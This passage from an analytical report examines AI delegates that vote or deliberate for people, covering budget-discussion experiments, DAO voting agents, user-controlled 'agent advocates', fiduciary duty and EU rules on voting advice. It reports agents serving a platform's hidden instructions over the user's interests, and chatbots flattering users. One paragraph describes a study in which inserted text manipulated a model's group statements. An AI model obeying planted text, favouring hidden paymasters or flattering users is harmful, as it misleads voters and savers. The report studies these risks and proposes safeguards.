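| Joining the discussion | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent | 6.9 |
| Leaving it to a single AI system | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the difference in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. But agents recovered only a little over half of the difference in the table, and 40% of the difference in ratings given during the processes.

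Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said. But the agent's perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for joining the discussion themselves, so better predictions alone may not make delegates as popular as taking part. One participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". The experiment couldn't show how agents compare with an ordinary debate, because nobody had a discussion with another human. When asked whether they would prefer agents or an ordinary debate, participants split evenly.

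Four in five participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system, and another of the researchers' experiments suggests their concern was justified. In 5,947 discussions between agents that represented invented people, an agent had more influence when told to write longer messages or cooperate less. In a repeat that used only Google's Gemini models, having an agent in the discussion raised the overlap between a person's preferred budget and the final one by 6.2 percentage points. Telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of five added about 3.4 points, and telling it to cooperate as little as possible instead of as much as possible added about three.

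In the main experiment, which mixed models from five companies, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Citizens who could afford better delegates could therefore have more influence than others, even if everyone had an equal vote.

### What people choose to tell their delegates

A delegate also depends on what its owner tells it, and people have reasons to hold back. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this with a model of two people, Alice and Bob, who must reach a joint decision. The AI starts with a general assumption about what people want, and each person chooses how much to reveal to their delegate. On average, the delegate's position is:

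Delegate's position = λ × owner's true view + (1 − λ) × AI's starting assumption

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the owner reveals more. The decision is the average of the two delegates' positions. Alice and Bob each want a decision close to their own view, but explaining themselves takes effort, and full disclosure would take more effort than it could ever be worth.

The table applies the cost formula from the researchers' simulations to three cases. All views are measured relative to the AI's starting assumption, which is set at zero.

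| Alice's view | Bob's view | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Delegates' decision | Decision if both took part directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 81% | 0% | 1.2 | 2 |

When Alice and Bob agree, each leaves some of the explaining to the other, so the decision is closer to the AI's assumption than either of them wants. When they disagree, each reveals more to stop the other from pulling the decision away. Their efforts cancel out, and the decision is the same as if they had taken part directly. In the last case, Bob says nothing and the decision is still closer to his view than if both had taken part directly, because he already agrees with most of what the AI assumes.

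Chen and colleagues model only two people, but the problem is worse in larger groups because each delegate has less effect on the average, so its owner has less reason to explain their views to it. If everyone held Alice's view, the same formulas imply that nobody in a group of 18 or more would reveal anything. The delegates would all vote for the AI's starting assumption, which none of their owners hold. Real people might explain themselves out of duty or because they enjoy it, but the weak incentive to do so is the same problem of rational ignorance that delegates were supposed to overcome.

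The model assumes that people reveal too little but don't lie. Exaggerating would help them whenever the decision is a simple average, because someone whose true position is 3 could claim 6 and pull the result closer to 3. In the discussions that Anthis and colleagues ran, agents gained influence by stating their owners' preferences in numbers, but exaggerated numbers gained them no more influence than honest ones, and less in the main experiment.

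### Delegates with real votes

AI delegates already cast binding votes in some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that manage shared money or software through votes recorded on a blockchain. Members usually get votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, and many never vote. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents that would learn from a member's past actions and vote on the member's behalf. BeTrueCore, a rival project, accepts in its post *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* that low turnout is a problem, but wants members to vote for themselves, with better privacy protection.

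Delegation is technically simple. Realms, a platform for DAOs, documents how members can assign their voting power to an account that an AI agent controls. On DeGov, another platform, each DAO has one shared agent that votes automatically before each deadline for everyone who has delegated to it. The platform always lists this agent first among the delegates, which may well win it extra votes. According to a forum post, *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, the agent is in use at ENS DAO, which oversees a naming system for Ethereum. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes several agents with declared biases, such as a focus on public goods, so that members can pick the one they agree with.

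The blockchain network Polkadot gave an AI system votes that members had not individually assigned to it. *Cybergov V0* describes the system, which votes automatically in referendums on Polkadot and its sister network Kusama. The system won a place in Decentralized Voices, a programme in which the Web3 Foundation lent voting power to selected delegates. Internoun's *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application* sought a place in the same round for another AI agent, which was already running on Ethereum. The foundation ended the programme after that round, according to Blockchain News' *Web3 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices Vote Delegation Program*.

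These cases show that software can cast votes reliably enough for some organisations to allow it. They are much weaker evidence about digital twins, because agents with one shared policy work more like a proxy adviser than a model of each member. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter in a simulation on more than 3,000 real proposals and compared its decisions with the human results, but its votes didn't count.

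AI has featured in some public elections as a candidate instead of a voter. Gudiño-Rosero reports that in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, a candidate who promised to let AI run the city won 4,013 votes in 2018, but a second attempt in 2022 won only 516. A single AI politician for everyone differs from a delegate for each citizen, so these results are weak evidence of whether people would use a delegate.

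### Should citizens vote through delegates?

The best argument for delegates is that most people currently have no say on most decisions. A Brazilian who preferred Lula's health policy and Bolsonaro's tax policy had to choose one whole programme, whereas a delegate could support each policy separately. It could also vote on a water board's budget, which few citizens read. Such decisions are otherwise left to the few who turn up, often because they have something to gain. A delegate that gets a person's view right three times in four would give officials some information about people they would otherwise not hear from.

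Critics reply that democracy should change opinions as well as count them. People may reconsider when they hear a good argument from the other side, and they can miss that chance if a delegate takes part in the discussion for them. Delegates don't necessarily remove this benefit. In the budget experiment, people changed their own allocations by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent had represented them, compared with 15.4 after they joined the discussion themselves. But some of that change may come from answering the same question twice. Outside an experiment, few people would follow what their delegate was doing, and their political skills could fade.

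Delegates could also preserve views their owners no longer hold. Someone who told an agent two years ago that benefits were too generous may have since lost their job. When a user edits an opinion, Habermolt cannot distinguish a corrected mistake from a change of mind. If millions of delegates relied on old interviews, a politician who persuaded the public would see no effect until people updated their agents.

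It is also unclear who would be responsible for the result. Suppose delegates vote to close a hospital. Their owners may never have heard of the proposal, the developers only supplied the software, and there is no representative to vote out. One could hold the owners responsible because they chose to delegate, just as one might with someone who appoints a human proxy, but that is fair only if they had a realistic chance to learn about the vote and stop it.

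AI delegates are also hard to reconcile with the secret ballot. Lavi replies to worries about privacy that armies and banks protect their systems, and that people now share their political views freely online. But Lavi overlooks one purpose of secrecy: to stop voters from proving how they voted. Owners need to see their delegate's votes to correct them, but they can then also show the record to an employer, a violent partner or a vote buyer.

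Attackers could target the delegates' discussions. Gudiño-Rosero had a language model write group statements from the opinions of participants in a British experiment, then inserted text designed to manipulate the model. In 57.9% of cases, the attacks changed whether the statement supported a proposal, opposed it or took neither side. Defences reduced this to 20.2%, but also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. The model was most vulnerable when opinion was evenly divided, which is when a changed statement matters most.

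Supporters propose keeping people in control through approval by exception, in which the delegate tells its owner how it plans to vote and then votes that way unless the owner objects. In the earlier example, where delegates reversed a 52% majority, at least 39% of the people they misread would have to notice and object to restore the right result. A right to override does little if hardly anyone uses it, and only 9% of Habermolt's users ever revised an opinion, though people would presumably pay more attention to a binding vote.

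Stricter limits would help more. HackQuest's *Regent*, a prototype for DAOs, gives an agent permission only to vote, for a set number of votes and until a set date. The owner can cancel that permission in one step. An expiry date would force the delegate to interview its owner again, so its record of the owner's views would be less likely to be out of date. A delegate could also abstain when it was unsure and the owner hadn't replied. Both rules would bring back some of today's unequal turnout, because people with little time would be the least likely to renew or reply.

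Many people who follow this field are sceptical of handing decisions to AI. At a workshop on AI and democracy, 57 participants voted on 33 statements. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, they most strongly rejected the prediction that by 2036 people would be better off leaving decisions to AI agents. Lavi, who favours the idea, concedes that leaders would have to build a system that takes away their own power.

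Delegates could be useful sooner if they only told people which decisions to look at. A council with 200 minor proposals could let each resident's agent pick the three that the resident would care about most and send a short notice before the vote. A wrong guess would waste a few minutes of the resident's time or leave them uninformed, as most residents already are, but it wouldn't cast a vote they didn't intend.

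## Agents that answer to the user

Even an agent that only picks three council proposals for a resident to read has some power over that resident, and so does anyone who can change how it picks. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that users should have this power. They propose policies but don't test an agent.

### Representatives and go-betweens

Kapoor and colleagues begin with two kinds of intermediary. A lawyer represents one client and should advance that client's interests. An online marketplace stands between buyers and sellers, takes a cut and decides how they may deal with each other. A platform agent is an AI agent that works like the marketplace. It runs errands for the user, but a company such as Google, Amazon or Meta controls it and designs it to serve the company.

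Such an agent would know far more about its users than a search engine does. Targeted advertising mostly relies on statistical guesses and rarely changes what any one person does. An agent that reads someone's email and manages their savings could know them as well as a close friend does, and its owner could use that knowledge to influence them individually. A saver who no longer compares funds would probably not notice if the agent favoured a fund company that shares revenue with the agent's owner. A voter who gets all their news through the agent would depend on it to select and describe the stories.

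Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default. The big companies already have the users, the data and billions invested in AI, and newer firms such as OpenAI want to become platforms themselves.

The alternative is for users to control their agent's instructions and data, and for the agent to act only for them. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of agent an "agent advocate". It would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. When two people did business, each would have their own agent.

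They don't think the market will produce such agents without help. They want governments to fund AI models and computing power that no platform owns, and competition regulators to stop platforms from shutting out users' agents. Otherwise a broker, for example, could block outside agents and force its customers to use its own. Agents would also carry credentials describing their abilities and identifying the person or company responsible for their actions. Clearing houses, like those that handle payments, would watch for fraud and collusion between agents.

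### What control means in practice

Control has several parts, and a user can have some without the others. The table compares a typical chatbot with a fully user-controlled agent.

| | Company-run chatbot | User-controlled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the instructions? | The company, often in a hidden text; the user adds requests | The user, who can read all of them |
| Who holds the memory? | The company | The user |
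| Who pays? | The user, advertisers or business partners | The user or a public body |
| Who can inspect its work? | The company sees the records; the user sees the answer | The user sees what it read, did and rejected |
| What happens if the user switches? | The new chatbot has to learn about them again | Memory and instructions move too |

Hidden instructions are the most direct threat to a chatbot's loyalty to its user. A saver might ask for the cheapest world index fund when the company has secretly instructed the chatbot to mention a partner's fund first. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that such instructions could breach the duty of loyalty in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

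Replacing advertising with subscriptions helps less than it seems to, because the company still wants subscribers to renew and so has a reason to flatter them.

Inspection has limits too. A full record would show a saver which funds the agent considered and rejected, which a broker's statement doesn't. But it wouldn't prove why the agent rejected them, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

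Switching agents is hard because an agent becomes more useful as it learns about its user. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people export personal data they gave a company, but regulators' guidance excludes what the company inferred from it. A voter could export years of conversations and still leave behind the profile that the old agent used to tailor its advice.

### A constitution written by the voter

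Andy Hall has built a simple version of the first row of the table, in which a voter writes the instructions. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* he sets out four principles for a voting adviser:

1. It takes the user's values as stated and doesn't guess them from their background.
2. It checks candidates' claims against independent evidence.
3. It separates disputes about facts, on which it gives a view, from disputes about values, which it leaves to the user.
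4. It admits when it doesn't know enough.

Hall wants to avoid two extremes, a paternalistic adviser that tries to change the user's priorities and one that agrees with everything the user believes.

His prototype runs on Claude Sonnet, with a short instruction to help the user decide how to vote in the 2026 midterms. The user writes the principles the adviser should follow in a "constitution" on the left half of the screen and talks to the adviser on the right. The user can then edit the constitution and see how the advice changes. Hall uses the prototype to teach executives at Stanford and has put it online, but he reports no measurements of whether it improves anyone's choices.

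The following example, including the AI answers, is invented to show what a constitution can and can't do. A city of 40,000 households votes on whether to borrow $60 million to build 300 flats for tenants on low incomes. At 4% interest over 30 years, the repayments are $3.47 million a year, or about $87 per household. Campaigners for the measure promise rents $1,000 a month below the market. According to city records, rents in the last such project were $500 a month below the market.

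Two voters ask whether to support the measure. The first has written, "A dollar saved by a poor tenant matters three times as much to me as a dollar of cost to other households." The second has written, "Count every dollar equally, and support spending only if the benefits exceed the cost."

| | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' savings per year | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
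| Weight on those savings | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted benefit | $5.4 million | $1.8 million |
| Cost per year | $3.47 million | $3.47 million |
| Advice | Vote yes | Vote no |

Both voters get the same facts, and the advice differs only because their values do. Checking the campaign's claim changes the advice to the second voter. An adviser that accepted the campaign's figure of $1,000 a month would have put the tenants' savings at $3.6 million a year and told both to vote yes. A good adviser would also say that the answer changes at a weight of about 1.9, so that a voter who had chosen three without much thought could reconsider. It would also admit that it doesn't know how the new flats would affect other rents.

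But neither constitution specifies how to treat the years after the city has repaid the debt. If the flats last 60 years and a dollar saved in the distant future counts as much as one saved today, the tenants save $108 million in total. That is more than the $104 million in repayments, so the second voter should vote yes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges, who face the same problem when statutes and precedents don't settle a case and have to fill the gap by weighing competing principles. If the adviser fills such a gap without asking the voter, the voter gets a judgement that the model learned in training from a company whose influence the constitution was supposed to limit.

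### Whose model is it?

Writing the instructions doesn't give the user control of the model, and Hall's prototype still depends on Anthropic. In Free Systems he asks for something close to a fiduciary duty, backed by technical checks that would reveal when an agent followed the company's wishes instead of the user's. Nobody has yet shown that such checks work on a political adviser.

Open-weight models solve part of this problem. Their makers publish the numbers that determine how the models behave, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The maker can't change that copy the week before an election. But any slant from training stays in it, and publishing billions of numbers doesn't make the slant easy to find.

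The supply of open models is also uncertain. In 2025 the leading ones came from Meta, Google and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Kapoor and colleagues expect Meta and Google to forbid uses that take revenue from their platforms, and they note that Chinese models have to comply with Communist Party rules, which is a serious drawback in a political adviser. They also doubt that ordinary devices will soon be able to run a capable enough agent. Most users would have to rent computing power and so would still depend on a supplier, though they could change suppliers and keep the same model.

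Second opinions from rival models are cheaper and available now, although they catch one owner's slant more easily than errors that the models share.

Disagreement between models may be more useful to a voter than agreement. If two models give opposite answers based on the second voter's constitution, she can ask for the assumptions behind each. She would then find out that she had never decided how much the distant future should count.

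### Defaults, errors and money

Most people won't write a constitution for their AI adviser. Kapoor and colleagues assume that few users will build their own agents, and hope that small companies will build them instead. A reader of Hall's essay objected that requiring a constitution would make the adviser useless to 95% of voters, because they haven't thought the issues through. The 95% figure is a guess, but the objection is sound. Even Habermolt's users, who had chosen to join an experimental AI site, rarely corrected their agents.

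The reader suggests that the adviser start from the one or two things a voter is sure about, find the candidates who agree, and then ask only about issues on which those candidates differ. This would take far less effort than writing principles from scratch, but voters who don't understand a question would tend to guess, as they do with voting guides.

Unions, churches or newspapers could also publish ready-made constitutions. Voters who adopted one would be choosing an intermediary, as Vanguard's savers do when they pick a voting policy, and these organisations would gain influence. But anyone could read and criticise the text, which is impossible with a company's hidden instructions.

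A loyal agent can also help its user act on a mistake. If a voter writes, "Assume that rent caps never reduce the supply of flats," and the agent simply obeys, it will give bad advice whenever that assumption is false. *AI Agents and the Law* distinguishes loyalty from helpfulness because following directions efficiently isn't the same as serving someone's interests. Hall's third principle suggests that the agent should accept the voter's weights but challenge their factual claims.

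However, a user with full control can delete the instruction to challenge them, so user control protects people much better from the company than from themselves. An audit for flattery could at least show buyers which agents give in to users most easily, though some people would use the results to choose an agent that flatters them.

People who can afford better agents may also have an advantage. In the budget discussions described earlier, an agent's influence depended partly on which company's model it used. How much this matters depends on the task. A rich voter with a better adviser still has only one vote, and an expensive agent can add little to the advice to buy a cheap index fund. A better agent matters more in bargaining or short-term trading, where one side's gain is often the other's loss.

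Public funding for models and computing power would narrow the gap. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability. This might protect people with weak agents from bad bargains, but it would leave them with fewer partners.

They concede that nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, that the companies selling such agents might later turn them into platform agents, and that earlier attempts to decentralise digital technology have often failed. They still call agent advocates a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits some people and leaves nobody worse off, provided that the right safety rules are in place. That claim is too strong, because platforms would lose revenue, and a saver defrauded through an agent run at home might have been safer with a large company's security team. The better argument is that a real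 option to leave would give platforms a reason to treat users well, even if most people never took it.

### Does a chatbot owe its users loyalty?

In the United States, investment advisers, including the firms that run robo-advisers, have a fiduciary duty to be loyal to their clients. They must either remove a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) concludes that this duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI.

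For American savers, the legal question is whether a chatbot's maker counts as an investment adviser. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who advise others about securities as a business and for pay. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act didn't cover the publisher of a newsletter that gave all its readers the same impersonal advice. A chatbot tailors its answers to the saver, so it looks less like a newsletter. But its maker can argue that it sells a general tool and isn't in the business of advising on investments. No court appears to have settled the point for a general-purpose chatbot.

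The duty seems to improve human advice. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared American states where brokers owe their clients this duty with states where they don't. They found that the duty raised the risk-adjusted return on clients' annuities by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. On $10,000 invested for 30 years, raising the annual return from 5% to 5.25% adds about $3,200. The study covered human brokers and annuities, so it gives only a rough idea of what the duty might do for chatbot users.

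*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) would place the duty on the developer, which makes sense because nobody can sue software. Developers could not put keeping users engaged, or making money from them, ahead of the users' welfare. This would cover flattery as well as hidden commissions. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* adds a duty not to sell or use what the chatbot has learned in ways that harm the user.

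A duty of loyalty would be easier for savers to enforce than for voters. If two funds hold the same shares, a court can see that the chatbot recommended the more expensive one, but it can't easily say which party was in a voter's interest. It could still punish a developer that secretly took money to favour a candidate, and that may be the most useful thing the duty could do in politics.

### General tools and tools built to advise

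Whether Britain's FCA regulates a chatbot depends on what its maker set it up to do, so a general-purpose tool stays outside the regulator's remit even when a saver asks it for financial advice.

The line is clear for companies but confusing for savers, who can be protected when one tool makes a statement about a fund but not when another makes the same statement. If a saver downloads an open model and instructs it to act as a financial adviser, the saver is the one who set it up to advise. Savers who control their own agents could therefore have less protection, because there may be no regulated firm to complain to.

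In July 2023 the American regulator, the SEC, proposed a rule aimed at the technology itself. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to look for conflicts of interest in any software they used to predict or guide investors' behaviour. If the software put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosing it would not have been enough. Critics objected that the definition of such software was broad enough to include a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

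The withdrawal left advisers' existing duties in place. It also made little difference to people who ask a general chatbot, because the rule would have applied only to brokers and investment advisers. A chatbot maker that was neither could take a fund company's money with or without the rule, subject to ordinary consumer law.

### The EU's rules on influencing votes

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating voting advice. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote, and if people see its output directly. High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers have to manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems that influence voting.

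The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a chatbot that a party uses to win over voters as high-risk. They do the same for an AI system that asks for a voter's views and presents the party closest to them. The classification doesn't depend on whether the system changes any votes or whether a person makes the final decision. A questionnaire with fixed scoring isn't an AI system, so the Wahl-O-Mat should stay outside the rules.

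General chatbots are harder to classify. The draft excludes those with "sufficient safeguards", such as a chatbot that clearly refuses to give voting advice or one that offers only neutral facts about elections, parties and candidates. It doesn't state plainly how chatbots without such safeguards are classified. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, interprets the draft to mean that they can count as voting advisers, and asks the Commission to make this explicit.

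Inconsistent refusals would test that reading. ChatGPT's safeguards would be hard to call sufficient, since it recommended a candidate to most of the voters in the Yale study who had shared their views and asked for a choice. But the Act refers to what a system is intended for, and a company could argue that it never intended its chatbot to influence votes. A chatbot that reliably declines such requests is therefore probably outside the high-risk category, and one that readily matches voters to parties is arguably inside it.

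The guidelines won't fully settle the matter. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November, and EPD expects the final version by the end of the year. The final version won't be binding, and a companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

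The new regulation also makes the Commission's AI Office the only body that can supervise a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model, as with ChatGPT and Gemini. A national regulator that suspects a breach can ask the office to investigate, but the office has up to four months to reply, which is longer than most election campaigns. National authorities generally still supervise tools that a small firm builds on another company's model.

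The duties do not apply to systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Chatbot makers replace their models so often that this exemption may not protect them for long, but they could argue that a new model is not a significant change.

These rules may encourage the wrong kind of adviser. A small company that sold a user-controlled voting adviser, with published criteria and no hidden instructions, would have to meet all the high-risk duties. The provider of a large chatbot that at first refused to give voting advice and then gave it might avoid those duties until somebody proved that the chatbot's safeguards were inadequate. The makers of an honest adviser would also need to know what counts as "accurate" advice, and the Dutch and German tests measured accuracy differently. The final guidelines could set a test that advisers have to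 pass, such as a minimum rate of agreement with a published matching rule and similar error rates for every party.

### Comparing the safeguards

The table sets these proposals beside safeguards from earlier sections. The last column describes evidence on advice or voting where there is any.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who must act | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-controlled agent | Hidden instructions, lock-in | Developers, competition regulators, users | None yet; a reasoned proposal and a teaching prototype |
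| Open-weight model | Changes by the maker after release | Model makers, governments | A downloaded copy stays fixed; no test of its advice |
| Portable memory | Users who can't afford to leave | Chatbot companies, regulators | None for AI advisers |
| Second opinion from a rival model | One owner's slant, invented facts | Users | Partial; models share many errors |
| Audit for flattery | Answers that follow the user's hopes | Independent testers | A method in theory; one related study |
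| Structured party data | Advice that depends on which web pages are easy to find | Election bodies, parties, chatbot companies | One experiment: an AI guide with a vetted source brought choices closer to voters' preferences |
| Approval and override | A delegate that misreads its owner | Users | Weak; few people correct their agents |
| Fiduciary duty | Hidden payments and other conflicts of interest | Legislators, courts | Better returns from human brokers; untested for chatbots |
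| EU high-risk duties | Voting advisers that nobody has checked | Developers, the AI Office, national regulators | None; they start in December 2027 |

Safeguards that depend on users are the easiest to introduce but the least likely to reach people who take little interest in politics or money. Structured data and a duty of loyalty would protect people who never change a setting, so these two measures deserve priority over tools for writing constitutions.

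Most of these measures would not prevent correlated errors. Kapoor and colleagues accept that user-controlled agents don't address failures that many agents share. In the housing example, suppose every voter writes a different constitution, but all their agents run on one model, which wrongly predicts that rents will be $1,000 below the market. The different constitutions don't correct the error, because every agent uses the same wrong figure. Everyone who values a tenant's dollar at between about 1 and 1.9 times an ordinary dollar then gets a yes from their agent when the true figures support a no.
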